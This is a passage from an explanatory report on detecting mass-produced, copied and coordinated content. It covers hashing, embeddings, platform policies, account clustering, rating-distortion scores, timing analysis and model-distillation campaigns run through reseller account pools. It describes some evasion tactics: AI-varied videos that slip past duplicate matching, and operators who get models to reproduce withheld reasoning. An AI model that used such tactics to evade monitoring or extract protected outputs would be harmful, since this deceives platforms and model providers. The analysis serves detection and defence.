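One match or mismatch is weak evidence, so the computer repeats the process with, say, 100 different rules. Each text then has 100 numbers, whatever its length, and the share that match between two texts estimates their similarity with a typical error of about 0.05. To avoid checking every pair, the computer can divide the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare only texts that match on all five numbers in at least one group. If the similarity is *s*, the chance of passing this test is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 almost always pass, but the two comments about farms pass only about a third of the time, so a system tuned to find close copies would often miss them.

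Images need a different method, because saving a photograph at a lower quality changes its exact hash but hardly changes how it looks. A perceptual hash records the picture's rough layout. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Resizing a picture changes few of these answers, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half, so a platform might count two pictures as copies if they differ in ten or fewer. This simple version misses copies that have been flipped left to right. It also misses a new picture of the same scene made by an image model, because the layout will be different.

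Matching by meaning relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts or images. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more. They can match the paraphrase about pylons to the comments about farms, but they tend to put texts on the same subject close together even when the texts disagree.

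| Two texts | Same exact hash? | Shingle similarity | Similar embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred words, with one in the middle replaced by a synonym | No | 0.94 | Almost always |
| Ten words, with the fifth replaced by a synonym | No | 0.45 | Usually |
| A comment and a full paraphrase of it | No | Zero or close to it | Usually |
| "The line will raise our bills" and "The line will lower our bills" | No | 0.14 | Often |

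Looser matching finds more of an operator's posts, but each match is weaker evidence of copying. Fifty long comments with nearly the same wording probably have one source, while fifty with only similar meanings may come from fifty people worried about their electricity bills. A count of loose matches therefore measures both how popular an argument is and how often someone has copied it, and a platform needs other evidence, such as links between the accounts, to tell the two apart.

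### Counting the places

Breadth, the number of venues where a message appears, can reveal a campaign that counting copies on any one site would miss. If an operator posts the same comment once on each of 200 local forums, each moderator sees only one copy. The pattern appears only when someone pools the counts, as mail servers do through DCC.

A plain count gives a site with one copy the same weight as a site with a thousand. Suppose an item has 100 copies, 91 of them on one site and one on each of nine others. The count is 10 venues, although almost all the activity is in one place. An effective number of venues takes the shares into account. If *p* is a site's share of the copies, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

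effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The large site contributes −0.91 × ln 0.91, or about 0.086, to the sum. Each of the small ones contributes about 0.046, or 0.414 for all nine. The total is 0.50, and exp(0.50) is about 1.65. If each site had ten copies instead, the effective number would be exactly 10. This measure only illustrates how breadth could be calculated, and Google, YouTube and Meta don't mention it in their rules.

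The effective number, the lower figure, reflects where most of the copies are, but it isn't always better for finding misuse. The nine single copies barely affect it, yet they might be an operator's first attempts to enter new communities. The plain count includes them fully, but an operator's rival or a bored reader can raise it by pasting the item somewhere new, so an investigator would do better to look at both.

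Neither measure defines what counts as a separate venue. Ten websites may belong to ten publishers or to one person who registered ten addresses. Wide distribution is also normal for some genuine material. Hundreds of news sites carry the same agency story, and charities ask supporters to post an appeal wherever they can. Like bulk email, widely posted material is suspicious only when something else is wrong with it.

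### Platform rules against mass production and copying

Search engines and social networks can't simply adopt the email definition, because readers don't subscribe to a public web page or a recommended video the way they do to a newsletter. Companies have replaced consent with other conditions, all of which require a person or a model to examine the material.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a Search policy against "scaled content abuse", extending an older policy on automatically generated pages to cover mass production by people as well. Google defines this abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Its examples include using AI to make many pages that add no value, running copied articles through a translator or a synonym tool, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many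 there are.

Google doesn't specify how many pages count as "many", and no number would be enough on its own, because a large shop may have a million product pages that customers find useful. Google has to judge why the pages exist and whether they help anyone. Its guidance on generative AI refers website owners to its instructions for the people who rate search results, which cover effort, originality and added value.

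Google uses something close to cross-posting breadth in a separate policy on site reputation. Some companies pay to put their pages on a respected website so that the pages rank higher than they would elsewhere. When Google's staff review such a case, they may check whether identical or nearly identical material appears on several other sites. They also look at who wrote it, whether its quality and design match the rest of the site, and who takes responsibility for it. No single factor is necessary or sufficient. Google says it would probably act against an unsigned article on cannabis oil that a business publication had copied from an online marketplace, but probably not against a newspaper's coupon page just because some of the codes are available elsewhere. The policy exempts wire services and syndicated news, much as a whitelist would.

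YouTube compares a channel's videos with one another. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content", defined as mass-produced or repetitive material. A channel could lose its advertising income if its videos looked as if they came from one template, with little variation. Videos could share an opening and an ending as long as most of each one was different, and the test was whether an average viewer could clearly tell them apart. Reviewers couldn't watch everything, so they might concentrate on the newest videos, the most viewed ones and those with the largest share of watch time, but view counts didn't decide whether a channel had broken the rule.

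A second YouTube rule, on reused content, covers material from elsewhere that a channel hasn't changed enough. One example is a video that other creators have uploaded many times. The rule applies even if the original creator gave permission, so it doesn't depend on copyright. YouTube allows clips in a critical review or a film scene with new dialogue, but a copy detector can't recognise either exception without examining what the creator added.

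YouTube reworded its policy again in July 2026, although Tubefilter (2026) reports that the rules stayed the same. The policy now has three categories: generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas related to sensitive topics. Only the first is mainly about repetition. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, the second covers videos such as staged animal rescues, and the third covers artificial presenters who discuss health, finance or law. The third isn't content-neutral, because it covers only certain subjects.

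Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that some people who make videos without showing their faces say YouTube's enforcement has hurt them too. "AI slop" is a common name for synthetic material produced quickly and in bulk to attract attention. YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. The complaints don't show how often YouTube makes mistakes, but a person who narrates over stock footage can easily produce videos with the uniform look the policy describes.

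Meta mainly compares an account's posts with other people's. *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) announced that accounts that repeatedly reuse others' videos, photos or text without permission or meaningful changes would temporarily lose access to payments, and that Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people. Facebook also reduces the distribution of individual duplicate videos it detects. Copying alone can therefore trigger a penalty, although Meta must still identify the original.

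Edited copies are harder to classify. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) treats a copied video as unoriginal if the creator only adds a border or captions, changes its speed, or reacts to it with facial expressions. The video counts as original if the creator appears on screen and adds new information or analysis. Creators can appeal. Meta reports that views of original short videos on Facebook roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. This is weak evidence that Meta identifies copies accurately, because it had chosen to promote the videos it classed as original.

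None of these rules fits the fifty power-line comments well. The comments aren't web pages written to manipulate search rankings, and they don't earn advertising money on YouTube. They wouldn't break Meta's rule on unoriginal content either, because the operator hasn't taken them from another creator, and Meta allows people to share the same material across all their own Pages. Meta would have to rely on its separate rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

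### When every copy is different

Generative models make counting copies less effective because producing a new version takes almost no effort. An operator who once uploaded the same video to a hundred channels can now ask a model for a hundred videos with the same plot but different characters, voices and pictures. *The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Google, which owns YouTube. Abusive networks were posting unique, localised variations that were too different to fall into the same cluster of repetitive videos. Google's signals for detecting coordination also missed some networks, and human investigators couldn't keep up with the volume.

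The Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE) is a set of AI agents that investigates channels already suspected of working together. One agent maps the connections between the channels. Another examines their behaviour, including the devices and networks they use and whether they upload in bursts or at the same moments. It might report, for example, that every channel runs the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds. A third agent examines the videos for repeated scripts and other signs of automated production. A "root" agent checks the findings and decides whether the channels' activity is a coordinated attack or ordinary.

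SAFE therefore makes up for the missing duplicates by combining account data with more content analysis. Its content agent uses one language model trained to find violations of existing policies and a second to find videos that evade the first but break the "spirit" of a policy. This may help against operators who adapt quickly, but creators can't easily check their work against an unwritten rule, and the model may not interpret that rule the same way for every subject.

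Mathur and colleagues say that early use of SAFE has shortened investigations, but they give no figures. They plan to measure accuracy by how often the root agent agrees with a human analyst, so a case would count as a success even if both mistook a group of genuine channels for a spam network.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* describes a related Google system, the Scalable Cluster Termination System. Mathur, Liu and colleagues also criticize hashing, which fails because AI gives "functionally identical" videos different fingerprints. Their system first uses technical records and the timing of events to group accounts that probably share an operator or a script. A language model then judges whether the channels carry mass-produced synthetic material. Both steps must point to misuse. The system requires several accounts to be involved, partly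 to protect individuals experimenting with AI tools.

The system acts automatically when the model is confident and sends unclear cases to people. In tests on both stories read by synthetic voices and sexual material, 95 per cent of automatic violation findings were correct. The system caught 83 per cent of violations in the stories but only 68 per cent in the sexual material. Automatic approvals were much less reliable for violent or shocking videos that raise child-safety concerns, with only 72 per cent correct. These figures all measure the part of the system that judges content. Google has published no separate error rates for the part that groups accounts.

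Two other summaries of the same research describe the results differently. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months, an average of only 2.6 channels per cluster. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week with a false-positive rate below 0.05 per cent, which would mean at most about eight wrongly flagged candidates each week. However, the candidates were already under suspicion, so the rate can't be applied to YouTube as a whole.

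The longer paper adds that fewer than 1 per cent of decisions were overturned, but doesn't explain who reviewed them. If the figure depends on appeals, it leaves out creators who wrongly lost their channels and didn't appeal. This could matter, since about one in twenty of the content model's automatic findings of a violation was wrong in the tests. The extra check for related accounts may remove many of those errors, but Google would have to publish results with and without it to show how much it helps.

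## Account fan-out: many accounts run by one operator

Academic researchers have published much more detail than Google about how to group accounts by operator. They rarely have login or payment records, so they look for accounts that do the same unusual things and infer that one operator may run them all.

Their main tool is the **co-action network**, a graph that connects accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same link. It would find the fifty power-line accounts only if their operator kept using them, because accounts that each post one differently worded comment have no repeated action in common. If the accounts went on to share the same news reports or use the same hashtags, there would be more actions to compare.

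### Building the network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method and tried it on five collections of data from Twitter, now X. The method doesn't need examples of known fake accounts to learn from. It works like this:

1. The analysts choose a trace, which is something that independent people would rarely have in common. It could be a link, a picture, a reposted message or a sequence of hashtags.
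2. They drop accounts that did too little to judge. For reposts, Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten per account.
3. They record which accounts used which items, and how often.
4. They give rare items more weight than popular ones.
5. They calculate how similar each pair of accounts is and draw a link of that strength between them.
6. They delete the weak links. For reposts, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent.
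7. They treat accounts that remain connected, directly or through other accounts, as a cluster.
8. They read what each cluster posted to judge whether it is doing anything deceptive.

Suppose two accounts post four links each and have three in common. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine, which is also used to compare embeddings. If every link counts equally, the cosine is the number of shared links divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75.

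That looks suspicious, but the three links might be the biggest news stories of the day. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give each item a weight of ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that everyone posted has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. A link that only one account posted has a weight of ln 1,001, or 6.91. If everyone posted the three shared links, and nobody else posted either account's fourth link, the similarity becomes:

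(3 × 0.69²) / (3 × 0.69² + 6.91²) ≈ 0.03

Rarity weighting lowers the similarity from 0.75 to about zero. If only these two accounts had posted the three links, each link would weigh 6.22 and the similarity would be 0.71, so the weighting hardly affects a pair that deserves attention.

Weighting by rarity doesn't correct for how much the accounts post. In data on a Cuban influence operation, Silva and colleagues calculated how similar two accounts would look if they picked their hashtags at random from those in circulation. The typical similarity was about 0.2 for accounts that used ten hashtags each and above 0.9 for accounts that used 500 each. A fixed cut-off would therefore flag many pairs of people who simply post a lot, so Silva and colleagues instead compare each pair's similarity with what chance would produce for equally active accounts.

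Keeping a fixed percentage of links controls how many the analysts have to inspect, but it doesn't show that any of them are suspicious. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs. If every pair had some similarity, keeping the strongest 0.5 per cent would leave about 2,500 links, even if nobody on the network was coordinating anything.

### What the clusters contain

Silva and colleagues tested their version, which used reposts, hashtags and links, on nine operations that platforms had already attributed to state actors. The best variant had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.75, but results varied widely between operations. It separated a Venezuelan operation's accounts from genuine ones almost perfectly, and did nearly as well on the Cuban operation, at 0.97. On one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, worse than guessing, because it usually rated genuine accounts as more coordinated than fake ones.

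These scores cover only accounts active enough to compare, meaning those with at least ten posts of one kind, such as posts with links, and at least ten different items that other accounts had also used. Only about half of the operations' accounts qualified.

Shared usernames are much stronger evidence of a common operator than shared popular links. Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times, which is possible when one account gives up a name and another takes it. Using only usernames and not the content of posts, they linked 7,879 accounts, including six that passed seven names among themselves. Some of those names suggested support for Donald Trump and others opposition to him, and the accounts seemed to be raising money from both sides. Ordinary users have little reason to trade usernames, so even a few shared names are worth investigating.

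A sequence of hashtags can be equally distinctive but have an innocent explanation. Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent the president a message whenever someone died from gun violence. One program wrote for all of them, but the account owners may still have been real people. Activists who openly coordinate can look the same, so Pacheco and colleagues say their method detects coordination but not intent or authenticity.

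They also checked whether the coordinated accounts looked automated. In two of the three collections where they could check, most of the accounts had scores typical of humans. A platform that looks only for bots would therefore miss many coordinated accounts, including those that paid staff operate by hand.

### The TikTok study

Most of this research used Twitter, where people repost messages and share links much more than they do on TikTok. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to 1.35 million videos about the US presidential election, posted by 362,000 users between August and October 2024. They built a separate network for each signal in each month. In most of these networks, they kept only the most central accounts, those with strong links to many other well-connected accounts.

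| Signal | What the network contained |
|---|---|
| The same hashtags in the same order | 68 coordinated accounts in August, 68 different ones in September and 19 in October |
| Links to the same website in video descriptions | 16 accounts in August, 33 in September and none in October |
| Uploads within the same five minutes | Four groups in August and two main ones in September |
| Identical speech, posted in the same second at least twice | 102 accounts in August and 42 in September |
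| Nearly identical video, posted in the same second at least twice | 67 accounts in August |
| Duets and Stitches with the same users | No suspicious groups |
| Video replies to the same users | A group of active partisans, but no sign of central control |
| Links in comments | Few links, mostly to other TikTok videos |

The usernames of all 68 accounts in the first hashtag group began with the same candidate's name, and 624 of their videos carried the same five hashtags in the same order. More than a third of the group's videos had AI-generated voices, of nine types. The operators sometimes put new speech over the same pictures or new pictures under the same speech, so a search for exact copies would miss these videos. They varied the hashtags much less, probably because they wanted TikTok to recommend the videos to people interested in those subjects.

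The September hashtag group disguised its videos differently, showing political material on the left of the screen and something unrelated, such as chocolate-making, on the right. In a group found that month through the speech signal, the videos had identical audio but different pictures. Much of the audio imitated a candidate's voice, according to a comparison of 426 clips with 3,268 genuine recordings.

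Different signals found largely different accounts, even within the same campaign. Four signals each found accounts with one candidate's name in their usernames, but the four sets had little overlap. A platform that relies on one signal may therefore remove only a small part of a campaign.

Duets, Stitches and video replies failed as signals because ordinary users have good reasons to respond to the same people. A Duet shows a user's video beside someone else's, and a Stitch plays part of someone else's video before the user's own. When a politician gives a speech, many unconnected people use these features to comment on it. The partisans who replied to the same users shared hashtags and opinions, but they didn't post at the same moments or repeat the same messages. Luceri and colleagues concluded that they were genuine people arguing.

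The strictness of a signal's definition can also affect the result. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) found nothing useful when they compared transcripts in the first version of their TikTok study, which used 793,000 videos. In the published version, they counted only accounts that posted identical speech in the same second at least twice, and found more than a hundred in a single month. The stricter rule is easier to defend because two strangers will hardly ever do this twice, but an operator could evade it by posting the copies a minute apart.

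The study is good evidence that the method can find groups worth investigating on TikTok. It gives no false-positive rate, because nobody knows which of the 362,000 users were genuine. Two people inspected the clusters and agreed closely, but they were judging accounts that the method had already selected. Some groups had little to do with political influence. One sold merchandise to supporters of both parties, and another promoted videos about the stock market. The accounts in several clusters are no longer on TikTok, possibly because its own staff reached the same conclusion, but TikTok hasn't confirmed why they disappeared.

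### Starting from the damage instead of the accounts

Analysts who use co-action networks start with accounts and look for suspicious similarities among them. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) instead start by checking whether a product's ratings have shifted in an unusual way, without looking at who gave them. They look up the accounts only after they have fixed that evidence. This prevents an analyst from deciding that some accounts are suspicious and then treating whatever those accounts did as proof.

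The computer divides a product's ratings into intervals, such as blocks of 30 consecutive reviews, and compares the share of each star rating in each interval with the product's normal pattern. Suppose a product normally gets 10 per cent one-star ratings, 10 per cent two-star, 20 per cent three-star, 30 per cent four-star and 30 per cent five-star. In the latest 30 reviews, 60 per cent are five-star and each of the other ratings has 10 per cent. To turn the normal pattern into the new one, 10 per cent of ratings would have to move up two stars and 20 per cent would have to move up one. The average move, called the Wasserstein-1 distance, is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 stars.

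Even honest ratings never match the normal pattern exactly. In this example, 30 honest reviews would differ from it by about 0.24 stars on average through chance alone. If the computer added up the raw distances, every account that reviewed often would eventually look guilty. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the distance that chance predicts:

*d*ₜ = *W*ₜ − *b*ₜ

Here *W*ₜ is the distance in interval *t*, and *b*ₜ is the average distance that chance would produce with the same number of ratings. The evidence *d*ₜ is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 for the distorted interval. It is negative for an interval closer to normal than chance predicts, and it averages zero over many honest intervals if the normal pattern is correct.

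The computer then gives every account a score:

*S*ᵤ = Σₜ *a*ᵤₜ *d*ₜ

The number *a*ᵤₜ counts how many ratings account *u* gave in interval *t*. An account that gave one rating in each of eight distorted intervals like this one would score 8 × 0.16 = 1.28. An equally active genuine reviewer, who gave one rating in a distorted interval and one in each of seven honest intervals, would score about 0.16 on average, because the honest intervals tend to cancel out.

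Guo and colleagues tested this on historical Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They had no reliable list of real fraudsters, so they simulated fraud. In selected blocks of 30 reviews, they replaced six ratings with five stars and assigned the replacements to made-up accounts. They then kept the fake ratings fixed and changed only how many accounts shared them.

| Fake ratings per account | ROC-AUC |
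|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

With one rating per account, the method is no better than guessing, because genuine reviewers in a distorted block receive exactly the same evidence as the attackers and nothing else distinguishes them. As attackers reuse their accounts, they collect evidence from more distorted blocks than genuine reviewers usually do.

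A much simpler method did better in the same test, so the rise to 0.797 doesn't show that a platform needs the new one. Counting how many of the distorted blocks each account appeared in gave a ROC-AUC of 0.998 with two ratings per account and 1.000 with four or more. A fairer test compared each attacker with an invented twin that reviewed the same products at the same times in an unaltered copy of the data. By design, counting did no better than chance in this test (0.500), while the new method scored 0.744. However, the new method's score used the difference between the altered and unaltered ratings, which a real platform couldn't calculate because it has only one set of ratings.

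Guo and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a platform would face, hiding the invented attackers among about 1.68 million historical accounts. To find half of the attackers, an investigator would have to inspect 5,144 accounts if they were ranked by evidence score, but only 907 if they were ranked by number of ratings. Each attacker had given eight ratings, which was unusual among the historical accounts. The typical attacker had a higher evidence score than about 93 per cent of the historical accounts with exactly eight ratings. The method therefore seems most useful for choosing among accounts that are equally active.

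This kind of detection has limits that matter for AI misuse. Guo and colleagues exclude one-time attacks, accounts that cost nothing to replace, and accounts that a platform can't follow from one action to the next. Greater fan-out also makes detection harder, because each account is reused less. An operator who spreads 800 fake ratings over 50 accounts uses each one 16 times, but one with 800 accounts uses each only once. Detection also depends on the attack moving ratings away from their normal pattern. After a run of unusually low ratings, a few fake five-star ones may make a product's ratings look more normal.

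The method is content-neutral as long as the platform treats a shift towards one star the same way as a shift towards five. It isn't content-blind, though, because it has to use star ratings, which are opinions.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

AI companies have used payment records, network addresses and request times to find competitors who copy their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of sending more than 16 million exchanges to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

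Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got around this through resellers, which run large pools of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

In one example Anthropic gives of the prompts it saw, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data and complete reasoning. Many office workers might write something similar, and the prompt alone would give a classifier no reason to flag it. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

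The company combined several signals, and only some of them required anyone to read prompts:

| No reading needed | Reading needed |
|---|---|
| Accounts that sent requests at coordinated times | Prompts with the same structure |
| Accounts that shared payment methods | Requests concentrated on a few abilities, such as coding |
| Network addresses and other technical data about each request | Instructions to write out the reasoning behind an answer |
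| A sudden switch of traffic to a newly released model | Tasks especially useful for training another model |

The signals in the left-hand column connect accounts to one another and sometimes to a company. Anthropic says that it used technical data to trace the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data about the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of this shows what the accounts were for, because a software firm may also pay for many accounts with one card and switch to a new model on the day it appears.

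The right-hand column helps explain the purpose. Counting similar prompts is content-neutral, but deciding that they would be valuable for training a competitor is a judgement about their content. Anthropic's case therefore combines distribution metrics with content analysis, and it doesn't show how well either would work alone. The announcement gives no error rates.

### Later reports and reasons for caution

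In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign, according to TIC's en la Web's *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (2026), a Spanish article that draws on CNBC's reporting. Anthropic said Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If the accounts had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer could easily have that many, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have affected ordinary customers.

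OpenAI has made similar complaints. Computer Weekly quotes it as saying that Chinese companies rely on networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from the final answer. The operators did this without breaking into any database.

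The US government has sided with the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. A computer can check for all three without reading prompts, but these checks can't distinguish someone copying a model from a start-up that has just launched a popular product.

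The agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training. This makes false positives harder to correct, because a customer may never notice slightly worse answers, whereas one who loses an account can complain.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published totals but not the underlying records, and its announcement included no reply from the three companies it accused. Anthropic also competes with those companies and used the announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China. The government's list has at least one problem with dates. It names GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released the original R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation,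 which rests on several companies' records, but it is a reason not to treat every detail as established.

### Linking accounts by prompts and by timing

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports an independent test of whether a company could find a copying campaign from prompts alone, if the operator had hidden every payment and network link between the accounts. The test added 50 accounts to real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. These accounts asked questions drawn from training datasets, and each sent about as many questions as a normal user.

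The monitor summarised the topics of each account's questions and looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar summaries. It caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Methods that examined one account at a time caught almost none. When an earlier version of the monitor raised an alarm, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts.

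Khilar's explanation for the limits applies to most methods in this field. Ordinary users form groups too, as when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. These methods can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive group of ordinary users. People who test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems also stand out. When Khilar simulated such tests from three or ten accounts, they set off the monitor in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as copying did.

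The results may also overstate how well the method would work at a large company. The 50 accounts made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in each test, but they would be only 0.05 per cent of 100,000 accounts. Khilar found no version that worked reliably when the campaign's share was 2.5 per cent or less.

A second study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), uses no prompts, only the times when each request arrives and when its answer ends. Suppose an operator runs eight programs that share forty accounts. Each program sends a question, waits for the answer and then moves to another account. At most eight accounts can be busy at once, and the number stays close to eight because a program that finishes with one account soon starts on another. With forty independent customers, the number of busy accounts would vary much more.

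A company can check whether accounts take turns by dividing the variance of their total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for each account. Independent accounts give a ratio of about 1, and accounts that take turns give a lower one. If two accounts alternate so that exactly one request is always in progress, the total never changes and the ratio is zero.

The method works best when a company already knows part of the campaign. Khilar started with a fifth of the accounts in a pool and used the method to rank all the others. Within 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked the pool's remaining accounts above unrelated ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 to 1.00, depending on how the software chose accounts. Some of these tests used between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts from a commercial AI service. The method was much weaker without known accounts to start from, and a search for pools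 planted in that service's traffic failed.

One of the pools the method found belonged to a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts. The pool looked exactly like a copying campaign because the company's software worked in the same way. Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

The two studies suggest first using a content classifier or payment records to find a few accounts with good evidence of copying, then using timing to find other accounts that may share their software, including accounts whose prompts look harmless. Someone still has to check each of these other accounts before closing it, particularly when a reseller runs the pool, because the reseller's other customers may be ordinary people who don't know that a competitor is using the same accounts to copy a model.

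### Prompts on one side, audiences on the other

A copying campaign leaves nearly all its evidence with the AI company, because the answers don't need an audience. In the power-line case, the AI company has the prompts, while the social network has the accounts and their audience. As far as the AI company can tell from the prompts, the customer who asked for fifty comments could be a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on fake opinion, and the social network's fifty accounts could belong to neighbours who read the same local newspaper.

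Each record has an innocent explanation that the other could rule out. The novelist's comments wouldn't appear on the network under fifty names, and fifty neighbours wouldn't all get their comments from one customer of an AI company. Someone with both records could tell that one person was writing as fifty, and how many people saw the comments.

A platform that had found a suspicious cluster of accounts could send an AI company fingerprints of the cluster's public posts, much as mail servers compare fingerprints of messages, and ask whether one customer had generated them. The company could reply with a number, without naming the customer. Starting from the platform in this way might expose fewer innocent people than starting from everything a model has written.

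Resellers would make the answer less reliable. If the operator bought access from a reseller with 20,000 accounts, the fifty requests might each come from a different account, mixed with other customers' requests. The AI company could work out that one reseller ran the accounts, but only the reseller would know that one customer had ordered all fifty comments.

Existing arrangements for sharing evidence mostly serve a different purpose. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The American agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell several models to compare their records. Comparing records should help against a competitor who spreads copying over several suppliers, but it would do little about the fifty comments unless a social network also took part.

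## Timing: posts that coincide too often

Most platforms put a time on every public post, so outsiders can see when an account posts even if they can't see login records. These times can reveal an operator in several ways. Accounts may show **synchrony**, posting together too often for chance to explain. A single account may show too much **regularity**, posting at more even intervals than a person would manage. Or an account may show a **sudden change in habits**, as when someone's old account posts nothing for a year and then starts posting forty political links a day.

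Regularity is the simplest to calculate. Suppose two accounts post five times each, with an average gap of an hour. The first account's gaps are 58, 60, 62 and 60 minutes, and the second's are 2, 3, 5 and 230. Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average gives 0.02 for the first account and 1.6 for the second. Over many posts, purely random times would give about 1, and people tend to score higher because they post in bursts. A ratio near zero suggests that software is posting on a schedule, but newspapers and shops also schedule their posts.

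### How many coincidences to expect

Synchrony needs a model of chance. Take two unconnected accounts that each post 50 times a day. A day has 720 two-minute slots, and we can assume that each account posts in 50 different slots at random. Each of the first account's posts then has a 50 in 720 chance, about 7 per cent, of sharing a slot with one of the second's. The expected number of coincidences is:

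50 × 50 / 720 ≈ 3.5

Three or four coincidences a day are therefore unremarkable, but the chance of 20 or more in a day is about one in 700 billion.

Whether a count is unusual depends on how often the accounts post and how wide the slots are. If both accounts posted only five times a day, they would coincide at least twice by chance on about one day in 2,600, so even two coincidences would be worth checking. With ten-minute slots, the two busy accounts would coincide about 17 times a day by chance, so 20 would be ordinary.

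A platform doesn't know in advance which two accounts to compare, so it has to compare every pair. Among 10,000 accounts there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. If each pair of unconnected accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the threshold for flagging, the platform will still flag about 50 pairs by chance.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the platform's accepted risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of flagging even one pair by luck below 5 per cent, each pair would have to pass a threshold of one in a billion. The pair with 20 coincidences would still be flagged, but the platform would miss an operator whose accounts coincide 14 times a day, four times what chance predicts.

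### When everyone posts at once

These calculations assume that people choose their posting times independently, which they don't. If two people post only during the same 12 hours of the day, the expected number of coincidences doubles to about seven.

News has a much larger effect. Suppose a television channel broadcasts an hour-long debate about the power line, and two viewers each write 25 of their 50 daily posts while watching. The hour has only 30 slots, so the debate alone should produce about 21 coincidences (25 × 25 / 30). Under the simple model, the chance of 20 coincidences would still be one in 700 billion. A stricter threshold would not help much, because the debate makes the calculation wrong for every pair of keen viewers.

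One improvement is to estimate how many coincidences would happen by chance based on how busy the whole network was in each time slot. Another is to count only coincidences that recur on different days and involve something more specific than posting at the same time, such as posting the same link or using the same internet address. Most practical methods use some version of the second approach.

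### Coordinated link sharing

Researchers who look for accounts sharing the same link at nearly the same time must choose how close together the shares have to be. Some set this window by hand. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread* mentions a study that used a window of one second to find networks of bots and one minute to find coordinated accounts in general.

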